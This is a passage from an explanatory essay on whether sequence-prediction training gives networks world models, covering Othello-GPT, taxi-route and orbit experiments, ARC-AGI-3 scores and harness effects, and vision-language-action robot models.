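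These studies don't measure how well models perform. Researchers could take problems that people find equally difficult, some that depend on sight and others on taste or movement, and check whether models fail more often in the areas where their ratings differ most from people's. If models did fail more often there, and experience with sensors then removed the failures, the sceptics would have evidence that lacking such experience limits what a model can do.

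## Orbits, taxi routes and board games: does predicting a sequence yield a model of the world?

The rating and listing studies compared models with people. When researchers know exactly what produced the data, they can make a stricter check by comparing a network's internal representation with the truth. Three sets of experiments do this with a board game, the streets of Manhattan and the orbits of planets. In each one, a network built much like GPT-2 learns to predict the next move, turn or position in a long sequence, without being given any rules, pictures or English text.

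If the network learns more than which items tend to follow which, it may acquire a world model. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) define this in their survey *World Models* as an internal model that predicts how an environment changes over time and in response to actions. They share the common view that language models generally have no lasting representation of the state of the world and struggle to plan far ahead. The experiments test whether training on prediction alone must lead to these limitations.

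### Finding a board inside a network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps, and every move must flip at least one. To work out the legal moves, a player has to know the colour of discs all over the board, and those colours keep changing.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the network began with no information about which squares are neighbours. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, down from 93% before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because when the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it, the retrained network still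 had an error rate of only 0.02%.

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations. To find out how the network did it, the researchers trained a probe, a second and much smaller network, to work out from these activations whether each square was black, white or empty. On positions kept out of its training, the best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on a copy of Othello-GPT with random weights, so most of the information came from Othello-GPT's training rather than the probe's.

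A simpler probe, which only adds up weighted activations, got at least 20% of squares wrong. But Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that simple probes work well if they classify discs as "mine" or "theirs", relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white. So a probe may fail only because the researchers looked for the wrong categories.

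Information can sit in a network without affecting its output. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations to see whether the predictions changed. They chose a board $B'$ that differed from the real one in a single square, and adjusted the activations $x$ until the probe reported $B'$:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L(p(x),B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probe's reading, $L$ measures how far that reading is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. They repeated the edit in several successive layers because later layers otherwise partly restored the old board. If the network used its internal board, it should now predict the moves that are legal on $B'$. It did, with an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 for the unedited predictions. The average was 0.06 on boards that no legal game can reach, so the network cannot have been recalling positions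 from its training.

This is strong evidence that a network trained on symbols can learn more than which symbols go together. However, the evidence comes from a game with a 64-square board and rules that never change.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) doubted that legal next moves are strong evidence of a world model. They imagined a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows and seven columns, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, would make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because a column is rarely full.

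Their main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The pickup and drop-off points came from real taxi records. The researchers generated three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths after randomly changing the length of each street to imitate traffic, and random walks. Each training sequence contained an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. The largest networks had 1.5 billion weights.

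All three networks chose a legal turn almost every time, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible. A probe could also identify the taxi's current intersection from the activations in at least 91% of cases. By the standards of the Othello study, the networks had learned the map.

Vafa and colleagues then added a test they called compression. Two taxis that reach the same corner by different streets, with the same destination, can continue along the same routes. The test checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after both routes. They also tested detours by replacing some of the network's turns with other legal ones and checking whether it could still complete a valid route.

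| Training routes | Compression score (true map = 1) | Valid routes, no detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with imitated traffic | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Finally, they drew the street map implied by 6,400 routes from the network trained on random wandering. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. For comparison, they drew a map from correct routes with moves changed at random as often as the network made errors. That map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so the network's errors were not just random.

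The same researchers gave a similar test to eight language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and it scored only 0.21 for compression. The best of the eight scored 0.53. This test gives better evidence about language models than the taxi study does, though the models date from 2024 or earlier and the puzzles are very small.

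### A good map and a lost driver

In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas reported in *World Modeling in Transformers* that the taxi network trained on random wandering contained an accurate map. From its activations, they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. Given an intersection and a legal move, a probe found the correct next intersection 89% of the time.

The network also used this map. The researchers took rides that were one move from the destination, subtracted the pattern of activations for the taxi's actual corner, and added the pattern for another corner next to the destination. The network chose the correct turn for the new corner in 93% of 200 trials, compared with 8% when they added the pattern for a random corner instead. They also found a set of activations, a "goal compass", that encodes the direction of the destination. Without it, the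 network still made legal turns but rarely reached distant places.

The drawn map looked so bad because the network, though it had learned a good map, sometimes lost track of where the taxi was. The network stores more than 4,500 intersections in a space with far fewer dimensions, so their patterns overlap. When the signal for the current intersection is weak, the pattern for a different one can become stronger, and the network then makes a turn that would be legal there. The signal weakened sharply when a taxi had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the routes used to draw the map.

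The compression test has a related weakness. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, and the network had placed both taxis at the correct corner in all of them, including the 94 that failed the test. The failures occurred on the long drives that followed.

As a check, the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct corner throughout each ride. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on rides with many detours rose from 63% to 72%. So losing track of its location explains some of the model's failures, but more than a quarter of the rides with many detours still failed even with the stronger signal.

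The defence also covers only one of the three networks. In the other two, which were trained on sensible routes, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of intersections, so the original verdict still holds for them. Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast when they tested versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games passed, while the one trained on championship games failed, though it was also trained on far fewer games. Human writing is more like championship games and sensible routes, since people mostly record what they had a reason to do.

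### Orbits without gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with his law of gravity, which also applied to problems unrelated to predicting orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the law behind them.

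They trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of position in new systems were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then tested the network's inductive bias on new tasks. Many rules fit any small set of examples, and inductive bias is the kind of rule a learner tends to pick. For example, a physicist who has seen a few measurements of a planet will guess a rule that depends on mass, distance and speed.

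The test, which they call an inductive bias probe, starts from a candidate world model that assigns each sequence $x$ a state $\phi(x)$. For a planet, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers invent a small set of examples $D$ whose answers depend only on the state, train the network a little further on it, and record its answers to new sequences. They repeat this with many invented sets. When the answers are yes or no, one score is

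$$R = \Pr\big[\,m_D(x) = m_D(x') \;\big|\; \phi(x)=\phi(x')\,\big],$$

where $m_D$ is the network after training on $D$. It measures how often two sequences in the same state get the same answer. A network that always answered yes would get a perfect score, so a second score measures how often sequences in different states get different answers. Unlike the probes used on Othello-GPT, this test requires no access to activations.

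For orbits, the researchers used a version of the test for numerical answers, with 100 invented sets of 100 examples. The network often gave similar answers for planets in very different states and different answers for planets in similar ones. Next, they trained it to predict gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two bodies, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. A planet's mass hardly affects its path in these simulations, so they supplied two correct forces from every test orbit. Only the distance then changed along each orbit.

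A program that searches for formulas then looked for the law behind the network's predictions. It found a different law in each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. The program found Newton's law all five times when it used predictions from a very simple method that received the true states, so the task was possible.

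Vafa and colleagues also tested three general-purpose models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, gave the force at ten of them, and asked for the force at the rest, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor. Newton's law must have appeared many times in the training text of all three models, so the models failed either to recognise that it applied or to carry out hundreds of calculations correctly. The test covered only five solar systems, and it is weak evidence of how such a model would do if it could write and run a program.

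### Different training, different physics

The orbit network may have failed for the more mundane reason that it could not locate the planets accurately. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so the network began training with no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the trained network and found that it had only partly learned the order of the bins. A planet's circular path came out as four blurry clouds of points. Without accurate positions for two bodies, a network cannot compute the distance between them or the force that depends on it.

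In smaller experiments, a bigger network hardly helped and the gains from more data eventually slowed, but using fewer bins helped a great deal. Liu and colleagues then replaced the bins with plain numbers and added noise during training so that the network learned to cope with its own small errors. It now fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a whole curve, and they found that it represented forces instead, as Newton had.

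So a general-purpose network can find a Newtonian description by learning to predict. But Liu and colleagues already knew which law they wanted, and they shortened the network's memory because Newton's law depends only on the present state. Someone looking for an unknown law would not know which restriction to impose, though in much of physics a reasonable first guess is that the near future depends on the recent past.

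The study also complicates the premise that more data and computing power will not help. Adding more of both did little for the orbit network, which fits the premise. But the researchers fixed the problem by changing how they presented the numbers and how much of the preceding sequence the network could use, without giving it a body or senses.

### Whether next-token prediction is to blame

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* offers an explanation that would apply to any system trained to predict the next item. Such training rewards a network for telling two situations apart only if the difference affects what comes next. When Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks further to output the whole board, the incorrect boards often allowed exactly the same next moves as the correct ones. Similarly, an ellipse is enough to predict an orbit, so the training doesn't reward a network for learning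 about forces.

But the same paper contains evidence that networks learn more than this from prediction. The researchers tested Othello networks on new questions, such as whether black or white has more discs. A network that had first learned to predict moves answered that question correctly 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch. Yet the network that started from scratch did at least as well on both inductive bias scores, so those scores evidently don't measure everything a network can use.

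*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) also attributes the problem to the training objective, which makes a network predict observations instead of the hidden state that produces them. In its main experiment, language models and a planning agent received the same written description of a task. The agent used an explicit simulator derived from that description and behaved much more reliably than the language models, which attempted invalid actions and lost track of the situation. The paper warns against drawing a general conclusion about language models from this result. It also notes that the simulator came entirely from text, which counts against the view that text cannot supply a world model.

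Beckmann and colleagues' comparisons, though rough, suggest that the training data mattered far more than the training objective. A network trained on the shortest taxi routes, with simulated traffic, completed 0.2% of rides with many detours, while one of the same size trained on random routes completed 63%. In a smaller network, adding a second objective, to predict its own next internal state, raised the success rate only from 77.5% to 78.5%, though it did improve the network's map of the streets. The random routes were also nearly three times as numerous, so the gain from changing the data may reflect quantity as well as variety.

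*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the problem extends beyond small networks. The researchers assigned common words to the cells of a hidden grid and gave language models a long list of the words a walker would pass while wandering across it. In open models, whose activations researchers can read, words from neighbouring cells came to have similar activations, so the models had learned the grid's layout from the prompt alone.

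The models then had a simple task, which was to apply a rule, such as "go two cells down", to a new word after seeing a few examples. On a four-by-four grid, the open models succeeded about 40% of the time. When the prompt gave each word's coordinates, some scored above 75%, so the rule was not the main difficulty. Lepori and colleagues call such a representation inert, meaning it is present but the model doesn't use it for the task.

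GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost perfect when the coordinates were spelled out. Nobody outside the companies can read these activations, so it is unclear whether the models failed to form an internal grid or failed to use it.

This weakness could matter more than the errors of the taxi networks. A language model with frozen weights has to learn a new workplace, game or laboratory from its prompt. If it can't use what it works out from the prompt, its knowledge from pretraining won't fully compensate. But a model that can write notes or code could turn the walk into an explicit list of coordinates, the form in which Gemini succeeded.

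### What a list of moves leaves out

Othello-GPT and the taxi network trained on random wandering formed and used a working representation of a layout that their training data never described. This evidence counts against the ceiling argument's second premise, about what text leaves out. If the islanders reported every step they took, Bender and Koller's octopus could therefore learn the layout of an island from messages alone.

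Real islanders wouldn't do that, because writers leave out whatever they expect readers to know. A list of Othello moves, by contrast, determines the board completely, and the random taxi routes covered Manhattan from every direction. The experiments show that a network can recover a structure when the sequences contain enough information about it. The premise is mainly about how much information ordinary writing contains about kitchens, tools or other people's moods, and the experiments didn't test that.

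For the same reason, the failures give the premise little support. The Othello and taxi sequences contained everything the tests required, and Newton's law could be recovered from the true states in the orbit study. The networks failed in how they learned from the data or used what they had learned. Sutskever's complaint that models generalise poorly fits this better than the complaint that they lack a body. A camera might have helped the taxi network track its location, but a stronger internal signal also improved its tracking.

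These results don't settle whether the leading systems have usable world models. The Othello, taxi and orbit networks each learned one kind of sequence from scratch, and the largest had 1.5 billion weights. The leading systems have learned from maps, physics textbooks and rule books, have practised on graded problems, and can run programs to check their work. They could pass every test described here by applying something from their training text, or fail because the prompt was confusing. The successful results are also hard to extend to these systems. Beckmann and colleagues point out that their taxi world has a finite number of states and fixed rules, which no shop or hospital has. And researchers can't check the world model of a system trained on the internet against a complete record of the world, because they don't have one.

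## ARC-AGI-3: learning an unfamiliar game by playing it

Outsiders can't inspect the leading systems' world models, but they can test whether a system can work out the rules of a small, unfamiliar environment. ARC-AGI-3, a test from François Chollet's ARC Prize, does this with computer games that come without instructions. On one version, the best score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. The model that scored 62.7% scored 99.9% on another version.

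### Skill that training can buy

AI researchers usually measure progress by how well a machine performs a given task, such as a board game. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objected that skill depends heavily on prior knowledge and practice. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, engineers can make a system as skilled as they like at one task, and the score doesn't show how badly it would do at others. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. By this definition, a program that plays superb chess after millions of games may be less intelligent than a child who plays passably after ten.

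A test of intelligence in this sense has to make memorised knowledge useless. Chollet's first attempt was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one public puzzle, the first grid has green lines on a black background, and in the second, every black area enclosed by green turns yellow. Solving it requires the idea of "inside", which small children have, but nothing learned at school. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help.

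ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format of the first set but requires several steps of reasoning. People need about 300 seconds for an average puzzle, compared with about 30 in the first set, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

The paper's history of ARC-AGI-1 partly supports the premise that more text and computing power won't help. For years, language models pretrained on more and more text made little progress on the puzzles. The breakthrough came with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer, and models without such reasoning still did poorly in March 2026. So the sceptics were right about pretraining alone, at least for these puzzles, but models overcame the obstacle by reasoning more, without a body or senses.

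### A game without instructions

The older puzzles give the player all the evidence at the start, whereas in ARC-AGI-3 the player has to produce it by acting. Each environment is a turn-based game on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, which shape the player controls or what counts as winning. The prompt for models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and then explains only how to format a reply.

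The games have codes instead of names, because a name might give away the goal. The game tu93 is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols. A newcomer has to press keys to see what moves, find out what a guard does, and guess what will end the level. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. The designers relied on ideas that people acquire very early in life, such as that objects persist, things fall and some things pursue goals, and they used no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures.

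ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones, which have 183 levels in total according to *Schema* (2026), a paper on a system for exploring unknown environments. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games and keeps another 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones, so practice on the public set should help only a little.

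ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games because it included a game only if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it finished every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, but the estimate is plausible given ARC Prize's selection rule. A score of 100% therefore means playing about as well as the people who finished, which is better than the average tester did.

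### How the scoring works

A model earns points for finishing a level in few actions. Its score on a level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the model took and $h$ is roughly the median among people who completed the level on their first try. A model that beats the human count gets a small bonus, up to a limit.

In the Foundation's example, a person finishes a level in 10 actions and a model takes 100. The model scores $(10/100)^2$, or 1%. With 20 actions it would have scored 25%. The Foundation squares the ratio to penalize programs that simply try everything. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the fifth 5/15. A model that matched the human on the first three levels and then got stuck would score $(1+2+3)/15$, or 40%. If it had needed twice as many actions on each of those levels,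 it would score 10%.

To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as a human. The model in the example would reach that limit after 50 actions and score nothing. A model can thus have some understanding of a game and still score near zero, and a moderate gain in skill can raise its score a great deal.

This formula doesn't count thinking or anything that happened before the game began. The second omission matters more, because prior experience should count under Chollet's definition. ARC Prize relies on the novelty of the hidden games to make up for it.

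### From below 1% to nearly 100%

OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 took much less time. When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, at 0.50%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder reported in *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* that this result cost around $10,000 to obtain.

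GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%. The commentator Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called this both scandalously bad and scandalously good, and said that if the trend held, models would saturate the test by the end of the year. Scores rose sharply over about the next two months. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) records 30.16% for that model on 24 July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* records 62.7% for Astra in September on the Standard harness, the version of the test meant for comparing companies.

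Several models have since scored at or near the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October, then Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100.00% in November. The list has no column for the harness, so these figures cannot be compared with Astra's 62.7%.

On the same list, some models did well on the older puzzles but poorly in the games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. Finding a rule in prepared examples is evidently a different ability from gathering the examples by playing, though these models might also do better on a more favourable harness.

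### What a harness does

A language model takes in text and returns text, and by itself it keeps nothing from one request to the next. A harness is the program around the model. It sends the model the current frame, carries out the move the model chooses, and controls how much of the game so far the model sees again.

The last of these jobs had a large effect on the score. After GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result, OpenAI examined the official harness and found that it discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, which happened quickly because every frame has 4,096 cells. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises old material instead of deleting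 it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much.

Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use. ARC Prize then tested Astra with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it saved. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's private reasoning between moves and used compaction.

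| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributed the result to the software. Its best evidence is the bottom row, where Astra with reasoning effort set to none on the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort on the Standard harness by 34 points. It also criticised the press, itself included, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses.

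That criticism is fair, but the conclusion goes too far. The Provider Adapter gives the model a better memory but no information about the games. That memory was necessary, as a notepad would be for a person who forgot every thought after each move. But GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two kinds of help in OpenAI's experiment and reached only 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra never fell below 96% on the harder ones. Most of that difference must come from the models.

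Some harnesses do contain strategies worked out by the people who wrote them, which help on games they happen to fit. In a test before the release, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a version of one public game without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University had developed on other public games. On another game, it scored 0.0% both with and without the harness.

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in the vendor's own harness, far above the official 30.16%. This result is harder to judge because outsiders normally have only the public games, and ARC Prize has published a harness that scores 100% on those by replaying human moves. The claim suggests that poor memory on the official harness limited Opus 5 too, but it is weak evidence of how well the model plays unfamiliar games.

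### Whether developers trained for the test

Another objection is that the companies prepared their models for this kind of game. ARC Prize believes that something similar happened with its older tests, whether by accident or on purpose. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the ARC style, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, until the practice puzzles cover nearly every type of rule. A possible sign of this appeared in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC's files store colours as numbers, and the model correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colour code.

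For ARC-AGI-3, the evidence comes mainly from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks training on the genre would produce this pattern. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that one bad game could be a fluke, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning agreed that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole, though by less than on ARC-AGI-3.

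Anthropic hasn't explained the gain, so the objection remains open. Training on similar games would explain why scores rose so suddenly once the format was public, but it couldn't give a model the rules of a hidden game. At most, a model could learn useful habits from it, such as testing each key once and watching what changes. The human testers had presumably picked up some of those habits from other games.

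The objection does limit how far the result extends. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, warns that Chollet's tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. ARC-AGI-3 covers a wider class than its predecessors, but every game still takes place on a small grid with a handful of actions. It is now clearly wrong to say that language models can only repeat what they have memorised, but every score in this record is consistent with the view that they learn new things well only in areas where they have practised a great deal.

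### How Astra played

ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI systems, which would win only after much more exploration. On the Provider Adapter harness, however, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now describes the pattern as nearly all or nothing, in that a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands how a game works.

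Astra's notes help to explain how. It invented a compact shorthand for each game. In one game, where controls extend, shorten and rotate coloured parts, the notes listed the position of each control, the length of each part and the exact order of the next changes. In another, a line recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, what it was carrying and which way it faced. Astra wrote down these coordinates for itself, whereas earlier models had struggled to use a grid they inferred from a prompt and did much better when someone gave them the coordinates.

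ARC Prize also let Astra write and run programs, using a separate harness called PRO-LONG. In the maze game tu93, Astra began with a program for finding routes, added one for fights and one for patrols, and wrote another to compare its predictions with what appeared on the screen. The human testers had no such tools, so their results can't be fairly compared with Astra's. But Astra did guess at causes, act, and revise its guesses, a method that passive learners lack, according to the AAAI report.

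### Acting without a body

ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to the ceiling argument's second premise because the player can act and see the consequences without having a physical body. If learning causes by acting required a body, Astra should have failed. Its success supports Ma and Narayanan's claim that a digital environment with stable rules can be enough for this kind of learning.

It is less clear how much perception affects scores. According to OpenAI, a model receives each frame as text, so it reads thousands of symbols where a person sees a shape at a glance. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines scores on the test. ARC Prize had concluded the opposite because Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with the Duke harness. If the newer paper is right, reading grids as numbers was a handicap for many models. The highest scores suggest that a strong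 enough model can overcome it.

Interaction by itself doesn't seem to be enough either. The winner of a 2025 preview competition was a small image network that had no knowledge from text and learned by trial and error which actions would change the screen. It scored 12.58%, largely by trying as many actions as it could. The preview used only three hidden games, so a comparison with Astra is rough. Still, the best results have come from systems that combine pretraining on text with reasoning and interaction.

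People are still much cheaper than Astra. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task, on the view that true intelligence means solving problems with minimal resources. Astra's 99.9% score cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. Human testers were paid about $12.78 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved. ARC Prize notes that most of this pays for people's time, and that the electricity to match a brain's energy use would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. Astra looks more efficient than a person when measured by actions, but far less efficient when measured by cost. The price of a given level of performance may fall, though, and Astra's best run was cheaper than its weaker runs on the Standard harness.

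ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It had said at the release that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Unlike most real work, the games have fixed rules and a definite end. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended invention and of AI that improves itself.

The games also don't test whether a model keeps what it learns. Astra's weights stayed frozen while it played, so everything it discovered about a game was in its notes and the preserved record. That is enough for a game that lasts a few hundred moves, but an employee has to build on what happened last month, and these scores don't show whether notes and summaries would be enough for that.

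## Language models in robots

Physical work is the hardest test for people who reject the ceiling argument, because a robot has to act while its surroundings change and can't undo some mistakes, such as letting an egg roll off a kitchen counter. ARC-AGI-3's games, by contrast, don't change while the player thinks.

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox. Like Sutskever, he credited evolution with people's skill at seeing and moving. He added that abstract reasoning is such a recent ability that it may seem difficult only because people are bad at it.

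LeCun often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours, which no machine can do, although language models pass the bar exam. He also stresses that the teenager has seventeen years of earlier experience to draw on. A learner driver already knows that a child may run after a ball and that cars slide on ice. Researchers can test whether pretraining a language model on the web gives a robot a similar head start. Systems such as Meta's V-JEPA 2 are designed to get it from video instead.

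### From ready-made skills to motor commands

Google's SayCan (2022) used a language model only as a planner. The robot already had a list of skills, each with a short description such as "find a sponge". To choose the next skill $k$, the system multiplied two probabilities and took the largest product:

$$k^{*}=\arg\max_k\; p(\ell_k\mid i)\; p(c_k\mid s,\ell_k)$$

The first was the probability that the language model gave to the description $\ell_k$ as the next step in carrying out the instruction $i$. The second, from a separate network, was the estimated chance that the skill would succeed ($c_k$) in the robot's current situation $s$. A language model on its own might suggest a vacuum cleaner for a spilled drink. SayCan could choose only among things the robot could do, so it sent the robot for a sponge. Google reported that the system chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of 101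 instructions and carried it out for 74%. But it was limited to the skills that engineers had put on the list.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, does without the list. Developers start with a model pretrained on text and images, then train it on recordings of robots, many of which people steered by remote control. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, a paper from the company Physical Intelligence, write the training goal as

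$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_{t-T:t},\,C_t)\big].$$

Here $o$ stands for the latest camera images and joint positions, $C$ for the instruction and anything else in the prompt, and $a$ for the next $H$ movements. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the recorded movements more probable. This is the pretraining goal of a language model, with movements in place of words.

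The model can produce those movements as tokens. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) represented each part of a movement, such as a shift to the left or a turn of the wrist, as one of 256 values, so a whole movement became a short string of numbers. The network predicted these numbers as it would predict words. This method needs no new components in the model, but it is slow, and the largest RT-2 produced only one to three movements a second.

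Other developers attach a smaller network, often called an action expert, that produces continuous movement. Many train it by flow matching. They mix a recorded movement $a$ with random noise $\epsilon$ in some proportion $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and train the network $v$ to point from the noise toward the movement:

$$a^{\tau}=\tau a+(1-\tau)\epsilon,\qquad \min_v\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|v(a^{\tau},\tau,o,C)-(a-\epsilon)\big\|^2$$

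To act, the robot's software starts from random noise and follows $v$ in a few steps to a usable movement. This works well when the recordings show more than one way to do a task. If people reached around a cup sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, a network that averaged their movements would hit the cup, but one that starts from random noise can produce a movement around one side.

Physical Intelligence's π0.7 combines the two methods. Its main network, with 4 billion weights, learns to predict movement tokens. An action expert with 860 million weights reads the main network's activations and produces 50 movements at a time, about one second's worth on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before the model predicts again.

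### Whether the web helps a robot

Google DeepMind tested how much web data helped its RT-2 model handle objects, backgrounds and rooms that were absent from the robot recordings. A network with 5 billion weights succeeded in 9% of trials when trained only on those recordings, and in 42% when first pretrained on web text and images. Mixing more web data into the robot training added only two points at this size, but it raised success from 52% to 63% in a network with 55 billion weights.

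So RT-2 got a large head start from web data in knowing about objects, but learned no new movements from it. When asked for something that could serve as a hammer, the robot picked up a rock, although no recording had taught it what hammers are for. But it could grasp and push only in ways that its recordings contained. Physical Intelligence found a similar result in 2025 with an earlier model, π0.5. Leaving out the web data made no significant difference to how well the robot did household chores in mock homes, but made it worse at following instructions about unfamiliar kinds of object.

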